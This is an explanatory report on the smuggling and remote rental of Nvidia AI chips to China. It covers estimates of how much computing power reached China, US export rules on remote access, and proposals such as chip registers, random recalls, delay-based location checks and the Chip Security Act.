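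Some documents record only a plan. Bloomberg reported in July 2025, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. A company can get approval for a data centre long before it has any chips, and it may exaggerate its plans in order to win local support.

In November 2026, financing records turned up in Shanghai. *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a data centre there linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had installed a system with 72 Blackwell chips. The records describe such a rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (EconoTimes, 2026). Another record lists a second Blackwell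 server at the same site. As with Apex's claim on Speedmatrix, a creditor's paperwork revealed the connection.

The manufacturer was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder. On 30 November it said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). But according to a more cautious story from the French news agency AFP, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped.

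Gigabyte said the rack should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the rack got there. It did not name the customer, but said it believed it had since sent that customer more small shipments. It promised to halt deliveries if the customer had broken its agreement. Gigabyte also said it had shipped under an export licence. This may have been a Taiwanese licence, because sales to Malaysia did not normally need a US one in late 2025.

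A matching serial number shows that the rack in the Chinese records is a real machine that Gigabyte sold. If the number comes from loan papers, though, the rack may not be in Shanghai, because a borrower can pledge equipment that is somewhere else. The loan is also oddly large. A reported sale of similar racks to an Indonesian company worked out at about $3.1 million each, less than a quarter of the $14 million loan. The loan may have had other security, or the lender may have valued the rack at a high Chinese resale price.

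It is also unclear what the rack was for. Seventy-two Blackwells do very roughly the work of 180 H800s, so repeating V3's final training on them would take nearly two years. A later stage of training is more realistic. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 H800-hours to turn V3 into R1, its reasoning model, and such a rack could do that much work in about five weeks. But the rack could just as well run a model that answers questions from a bank's customers.

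| Claim | Kind of source | Does it identify a trainer? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global bought for two Chinese companies | Plea agreement | No | Those companies' sales records |
| DeepSeek tried to get chips through shell companies | Unnamed US official | Only as a would-be buyer | Payments or orders linking the companies to DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek trained on Blackwells | Unnamed US official; anonymous press sources on the smuggling | Yes | Job logs and serial numbers from the data centre |
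| Chinese institutions acquired restricted servers | Tender documents | It identifies buyers | Delivery dates and computing logs |
| A Blackwell rack reached Shanghai | Chinese loan records, a press report and Gigabyte's statement | No | A visit to the site and its customer contracts |

### A Chinese tenant in Jakarta

A Chinese developer can train a model without chips in China by renting them abroad, sending in its data and bringing back the weights. Megaspeed sells this kind of access to Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal described another arrangement in November 2025, involving INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

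According to the newspaper, Nvidia supplied chips to Aivres, the California server maker linked to the blacklisted Chinese group Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of Blackwell servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telephone company, which had INF Tech lined up as the customer. At 72 chips per rack, the order came to 2,304 chips. The racks went into a data centre in Jakarta in October 2025. INF Tech planned to use them to train models for finance and scientific research.

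Each of the five tracing questions has an answer in this arrangement. Indosat bought the machines and holds them in Jakarta. It is a listed company, and its main shareholders, groups from Qatar and Hong Kong, are on public record. INF Tech is the intended trainer. An inspector who visited Jakarta would have counted 32 working racks and found everything in order, but would have had to ask for Indosat's rental contract to learn about INF Tech.

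INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat also said it followed the rules. The Journal did not describe the deal as illegal, and US policy at the time generally allowed it. INF Tech's role is public because journalists found people and documents that described the deal, and the companies had less reason to deny it than a smuggler would. The Journal's account does not cover what INF Tech ran on the racks, which only INF Tech's or Indosat's records could show.

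### How US law treats remote access

During most of the smuggling cases, US export law treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The tenant receives the results of a calculation, and no controlled goods cross a border. BIS's 2025 warning about military uses did not extend the controls to ordinary commercial training.

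The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by requiring licences for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, if the chip supplier knows about this use. Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local hospitals and then rents them to a Chinese developer can come under the rule, even if its current owner took no part in the original purchase.

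INF Tech's racks would be well over the limit of 12 million. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, each chip scores about 40,000 on the BIS measure, so the 2,304 chips total about 92 million. If the arrangement is still running, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue it, or it could "face future export restrictions" under the rule. That threat is serious, but less so for a company that already has all the Nvidia chips it needs.

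The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also face arguments over whether past conduct was legal. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese customers remotely. In May 2026 BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Operators that relied on this, or on the 2009 opinion, will probably say so if BIS accuses them of a past violation.

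*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage saying the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the rule's term for AI). But the threshold measures how fast the chips are, not how long the customer uses them. About 750 H100s would stay just below it, and in five months they would supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. A body enforcing a compute cap would also have to count the hours.

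*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is computing, which is harder to establish than the tenant's name.

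Prosecutors can prove smuggling without identifying the final user, but to enforce the remote-access control, BIS has to show that the chips served a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent, and that the supplier knew it.

For H200s sold lawfully to China, BIS's January 2026 rule already requires the ultimate consignee to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In practice, the Chinese company that receives the chips would have to screen its own tenants.

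The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would go further by extending export controls to remote access itself, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The bill had not become law by December 2026. It still matters because BIS's rule works through shipments and transfers of chips, and because a later administration could withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

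A narrower bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help providers that worry about breaching customer confidentiality, but it would do little about those that profit from a customer and prefer not to ask questions.

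### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider usually has a contract, some proof of the customer's identity and payment records. It also knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. If Brackwater, the hosting company in the hypothetical Quillfish purchase, rented its remaining 320 H100s to one tenant for 90 days, the bill would show 691,200 chip-hours (320 × 24 × 90), about a quarter of the total DeepSeek reported for training V3.

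An investigator could use that to estimate the computation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 320 chips would perform about 10²⁴ operations over 90 days. The bill gives a fairly good upper limit on the size of a training run, but the tenant could have trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or left the chips idle at weekends.

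Network traffic helps to distinguish training a model from running a chatbot. In a large training run, the chips work almost continuously and the servers exchange huge amounts of data with each other, while comparatively little goes in or out of the building. A chatbot produces many small exchanges with the outside world, which rise and fall with its users' waking hours. A provider that manages the network can see these patterns even when it can't read the data. It sees much less if the tenant rents whole machines and runs its own software, and some recent chips can encrypt data while processing it, so that even the server's operator can't read it.

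Reading the data would also be a problem because hospitals, banks and rival AI companies rent computing on the understanding that the provider will not look at their files. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a less intrusive check, in which cloud companies compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. A furniture importer that reserves 2,000 chips to train a language model would look suspicious, but a small AI company would not, regardless of who was paying it.

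The Wall Street Journal reported such a case in June 2025, involving a Chinese company that it did not name. The company had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre. It had previously signed through a Singapore subsidiary, but as checks on customers became stricter, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company. The Chinese company registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Four of its engineers then flew in from Beijing with the training data on hard drives.

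At eight chips each, those servers would have held 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek said it used for V3. The story rests on unnamed sources, and renting the servers may well have been lawful. But if it is accurate, a tenant whose directors were all Malaysian replaced one with a traceable Chinese parent because of the stricter checks. The data centre's staff could see the engineers at work, but an auditor with only the new contract would not have known about them. Traffic records would not have shown the data arriving either.

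The November 2026 rule covers computing supplied "to or for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, so a Chinese company should not be able to avoid it just by putting another company's name on the contract. BIS would still have to show who was behind the tenant and that the supplier knew. A tenant may also be a genuine business, with its own staff, that has agreed to train a model for a Chinese client and hand over the weights, in which case its ownership and bank account might not look unusual.

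Suppose Brackwater's tenant is Marlpit Analytics, a Singapore company with local owners, a real office and a contract to build a model for the Chinese developer. An inspector finds all 320 chips in Johor. The bank identifies the businessman who owns Brackwater, and Singapore's authorities confirm who owns Marlpit. Brackwater's files contain Marlpit's registration papers, three paid invoices and a log of 691,200 chip-hours, all accurate. The developer is named in its contract with Marlpit, but Brackwater has never seen that contract.

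## How much diverted computing power escapes the cases?

The cases in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan involve deals worth about $3.6 billion. Prosecutors have specified how much reached China for only about $1 billion of that. Researchers who have estimated total smuggling through 2025 think it was several times larger, probably hundreds of thousands of chips. Their ranges are wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

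### What the charges add up to

Prosecuted cases are a poor sample of all smuggling. Investigators have relied on tip-offs, so a similar scheme in which nobody talked could still be running. Cases also surface late. Prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment ten months after the weeks in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

The number of cases also depends on how many the government can pursue. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's enforcement problems largely on a small budget and outdated technology. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was $55 million.

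Officials may have held back some cases too. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, sources accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of interference. Dozens of investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). If these insiders are right, the low number of prosecutions partly reflects officials' decisions.

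The charged values are also hard to add up because they mix completed shipments, failed attempts and seized goods. The table separates the value of all the deals from the value of goods that prosecutors say reached China.

| Case | Value of the deals | Value said to have reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $160 million | $50 million |
| Janford Realtor | about $4 million | about $3 million |
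| Order through Thai companies | $170 million | none |
| ALX Solutions | tens of millions | tens of millions |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | at least $510 million |
| Earthmade Computer | over $300 million | over $300 million |
| Singapore fraud cases | $390 million | no figure |
| Keelung | about $37 million | about $21 million |
| **Total** | **about $3.6 billion** | **$0.9 billion to $1 billion** |

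The total leaves out the $30.3 million in goods seized in New Jersey, since some may have come from Hao Global. It also leaves out the 917 servers in Singapore's newest charges, because the buyers allegedly got them from Aperia. The Keelung values assume $286,000 per server, which may be the seller's profit rather than the price. Most of the values in the table are still only alleged.

At a rough price of $32,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $3.6 billion would buy about 112,000 chips and $1 billion about 31,000.

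### Estimates of the total

The CNAS report estimated how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 by modeling two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and ship part of the stock to China. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts, a range of plausible values, then ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. That many chips would have provided about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year.

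Researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and more than one can advertise the same chips.

The most detailed estimate since then is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It covers 2024 and 2025 and measures chips in H100-equivalents, so that faster chips count for more. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half H100s.

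Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, first by adding up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that, and nobody has charged Megaspeed. The Megaspeed entry comes from a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported. The company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

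Epoch AI then reduced the list's total to account for doubtful allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the second adjustment. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect 24.5% of smuggling, the total is about 620,000, fairly close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation. The total is 1.5 million if they detect 10% and 255,000 if they detect 60%.

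The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on its estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than a trade like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. The argument is plausible for a company with invoices and bank records, but less so for a trader who sets up a new shell company for every order.

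The second method starts from the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In actual chips, the median is about 466,000.

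An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within that range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Owning or selling the chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia. At $32,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips on one route. Part of the gap has innocent explanations, however. Customs agencies often record imports by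 where the goods were made, so China could count a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as Malaysian, while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore.

Counting only documented chips gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total, and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions for $1.7 million. At the average price of those 56 chips, about $30,000 each, the two groups total around 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records.

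At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports analysts' claim that smugglers may have moved up to 1.5 million GPUs. That is more than the top of Epoch AI's range, about 1.1 million actual chips.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, though much of the remote access was lawful.

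The deals in the court cases cover about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, and the goods that prosecutors say reached China cover about one-fifteenth. The first share is close to the detection rate Epoch AI assumed, but it doesn't confirm that rate, because Epoch AI used several of the same cases to produce its estimate. The estimate also includes Megaspeed and predates the Keelung and Earthmade indictments, so its coverage differs slightly from that of the court-case total.

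### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of diversion to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. He replied that he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

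Huang also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections in which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". That makes the gap in Megaspeed's chip count more suspicious, though a company can have other reasons for keeping a supplier away from its equipment.

Huang conceded that smuggling happens but did not say how much. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), said only that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop. Before the hearing, Nvidia had called it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. Nvidia's description is defensible when measured against its worldwide sales, but the share of China's computing power is what matters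 for a rule meant to limit China.

An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Large clusters do break down often, and an owner who can't get support from the manufacturer will lose computing time.

Some of that support is available elsewhere, though. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from banned GPUs. Buyers also seem willing to pay higher prices. According to CNAS, one Chinese customer reportedly ordered servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, about 50% above the normal price. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises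 a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025.

Nvidia's position is stronger on the very largest data centres. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million GPUs needed to develop the most capable models. He added that smaller quantities could still go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia replies that China's military has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones.

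### From dollars to training runs

The calculation for Brackwater's 320 chips also works for Hsu's $160 million. At $32,000 a chip, the money buys 5,000 H100s. With the same speed, 40% use and 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the total is:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing those risks. The money in one mid-sized smuggling case could pay for a model above this threshold.

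The amount of computing power depends heavily on the price per chip. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips for his $160 million, because he was buying boards without the rest of the server, and those chips would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A Chinese customer paying $50,000 a chip would get only 3,200 for the same sum, and these would finish just short of the threshold. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, says that 1,776 of Hsu's chips are believed to have reached China. Those could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the same period, a little over half the threshold.

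All of this assumes that one developer has all the chips in one cluster, but Chinese resellers often sell in smaller lots. Epoch AI cites a vendor who told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The next table therefore divides the 5,000 chips equally among different numbers of buyers.

| Buyers | Chips each | Operations each in 90 days | Time for each to reach 10²⁵ |
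|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.56 × 10²⁵ | 58 days |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 116 days |
| 4 | 1,250 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 231 days |
| 20 | 250 | 7.8 × 10²³ | over 3 years |

The total computation is the same in every row. With two buyers, neither reaches the threshold in 90 days, though both could by training for another month. With 20, none could reach it before the chips were badly out of date.

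A model trained below the threshold can still be important. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for its V3 model, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same arithmetic. If four buyers had 1,250 chips each, each buyer could do nearly that much in 90 days.

Frontier developers now work on a much larger scale. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the bottom of Heim's range, would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 20 times as many as the 5,000 chips Hsu's money could buy. Those chips would need about five years to perform the same number.

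If one developer had the estimated total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, enough for a frontier training run. Epoch AI compares this total with the computing power that xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, had at the end of 2025. Nobody suggests that a single Chinese company holds all of it, and none of the estimates shows how the chips are divided among their owners, but a developer with a sixth of the total would have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

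## Could chips be traced without knowing who owns them?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China, partly because no government keeps a list of where exported chips are. With such a list, BIS could look for missing chips without first finding out who owns Swiftdata or who instructs a nominee director. Researchers have proposed several ways to track chips by their serial numbers or signals, or to measure the computing that a data centre supplies. Congress may soon make the Commerce Department require some form of chip tracking.

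Avellar and Grunewald examined ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for the six that deal most directly with chips or computation.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | High | High | Established |
| Fixed cameras | Whether machines stay where they are | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation | Relatively established |
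| Video walkthrough | Which chips staff can show an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Relatively established |
| Random recall | Whether the owner can produce a given chip | High | Moderate | New |
| Signal delay | How far a running chip can be from a known place | High | Low | New |
| Cloud capacity audit | How much computing each customer received | Medium | Moderate | New |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, and some look generous. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-funded buyer with state links would struggle to evade the check. On-site inspections are rated "high", even though the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged one with dummy servers.

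### Registers and recalls

A chip register would work much like car registration. The manufacturer would enter each serial number, and every later seller would report the new holder and site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run the register and that it also cover sales between foreign companies, though they doubt that every government would cooperate.

BIS could use the register without knowing a company's beneficial owner. In the hypothetical Quillfish order, the entry would list Quillfish as the holder of 512 chips in Johor, and BIS could ask Quillfish to account for any of them. Gigabyte had to search its own shipping records to trace the rack that reportedly turned up in Shanghai. With a register, BIS itself could have looked up the serial number and seen whether the Malaysian customer had reported a resale.

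But a shell company has little to lose by filing a false entry, so BIS would have to check the entries. It could, for example, pick serial numbers at random from the register and give the holders 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would inspect and return them.

A few requests can expose a large theft. In the Quillfish case, 24 of the 64 servers have gone to Shenzhen, which is 37.5% of the chips. If BIS asked for five chips at random, the chance that all five were still in Johor would be about 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, so Quillfish would fail the test about nine times in ten.

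Small losses are harder to find. If only 1% of the chips were missing, five requests would reveal the loss about 5% of the time, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it. The number of requests needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 300 would also be enough for a company with 100,000 chips.

That would add little work for the company. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year anyway. BIS could also lend the company spare chips while it had the originals.

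The proposal has holders use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would show where it collected the parcel. The deadline alone would not prove that a chip had been in the right country, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Those governments might reasonably object to companies on their territory having to hand property to an American embassy.

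### Counting chips on site and by video

If labels might be forged, an inspector can check the chips themselves. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which a working chip can use to prove which chip it is. This process is called attestation, and a dummy server with a convincing label would fail it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading the labels first, which is quicker, and using attestation to confirm the result.

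Cameras would reduce the need for auditors to travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering. A data centre could install similar ones. Where that is impractical, an auditor could direct an employee around the building on a video call and ask to see particular racks. Because AI can now generate a convincing live video of a room, the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code.

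Cameras record whether anyone removes a server but not what the server is computing, and they cover only the buildings BIS knows about.

### What a signal's delay can show

Delay-based location verification uses the same cryptographic key. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nobody could have prepared the signed number in advance, so it must have come from that chip.

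A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the reference server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a signal would take 26 milliseconds to make the round trip even through a perfectly straight fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China, since even Hainan, the southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a radius of 1,500 km, which still excludes all of mainland China.

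The reply does not show that the chip is in Johor, because a chip in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, could also reply within 10 milliseconds. To distinguish the two locations, the verifier would need a faster reply or a second reference server closer to the approved site.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. The delay sets a maximum distance but no minimum, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds some delay. A chip in Johor with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which is consistent with any location within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, and the verifier has to investigate further.

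The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip's reply to a server there would have to arrive in under about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, as putting the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond of delay, and each further tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay adds 10 km to the uncertainty.

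Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could manipulate the network to distort the measurements, and that anyone who gained control of a reference server could falsify them. They recommend many reference servers near high-risk countries and a register that ties each chip to a site. The register would also help BIS interpret missing replies, which it could do only if it knew which chips should have replied by a certain date. A server that does not reply could be in a warehouse without power, under repair, or running in Shenzhen with its outside connection cut.

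BIS might have caught the alleged Super Micro scheme sooner if every server had been required to respond to a location check from its approved site within, say, 60 days of delivery. Many servers would have failed to do so, and BIS would not have had to wait for an audit or work out who controlled the buyer, Company-1. The check would still have come too late to stop the first shipments.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the reference servers. At the high end, a year of the servers would cost about as much as 390 H100s.

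Even a perfect location system would not show who is renting the chips. Brackwater's 320 chips would all respond promptly from Johor while Marlpit Analytics used them to train the Chinese developer's model. The Indonesian racks that INF Tech arranged to use would also pass a location check.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require chips to be tracked. Eight House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill unanimously in March 2026.

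The bill had become looser by then. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip could leave the country. The text that the committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would accept periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a company could prepare for the visit. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies' own attestations could also satisfy the bill. If the Commerce Department accepted those alone, the law would add little to the end-use statements that buyers already sign.

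The March version also gives the department a year to require tracking, up from 180 days in the first version. Stronger mechanisms are optional and could take another three years after that. A record of every exported chip's location and end user, which recalls and delay checks both depend on, is also optional.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The act is not yet law, and its final text may differ from the March version. If it takes effect this month and keeps the March timetable, its first requirements will be due by December 2027.

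### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has already built a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for customers to monitor their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing.

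EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's location-tracking tool uses signal delay and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Nvidia has not explained whether customers must install the tool on older equipment. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

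The requirement would miss a buyer like Quillfish, which is not a cloud company and claims to want the servers for its own use. It would also leave Nvidia to collect the evidence about its own sales. A timed signal is harder for a dishonest employee to fake than the site-visit report in the Keelung case, but BIS would need the measurements, not just Nvidia's assurance that it had found nothing.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to name their customers and say how much capacity each needs. Brackwater could truthfully name Marlpit Analytics without saying who owns it.

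### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it. His account is second-hand and Nvidia has not confirmed it, but the company's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also suggests that it could. Engineers have also built a basic version for the H100.

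The industry's argument about reliability is stronger. Testing a prototype on a few chips does not show how often a system covering millions would raise false alarms. If 1% of a million chips that had not been smuggled failed to respond in a given month, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that nobody can do that without deploying it. Regulators could begin with large orders in a few countries, measure the false alarms and expand from there.

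Security is a serious concern because any feature that lets an outsider query a chip gives attackers something to probe. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, an earlier draft of the bill required the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms introduced no exploitable weaknesses. The draft also left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, for later study. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would prevent a chip from connecting until someone had verified its operating licence. Compromising that system might let an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, whereas compromising a location check would mostly reveal where the computers were.

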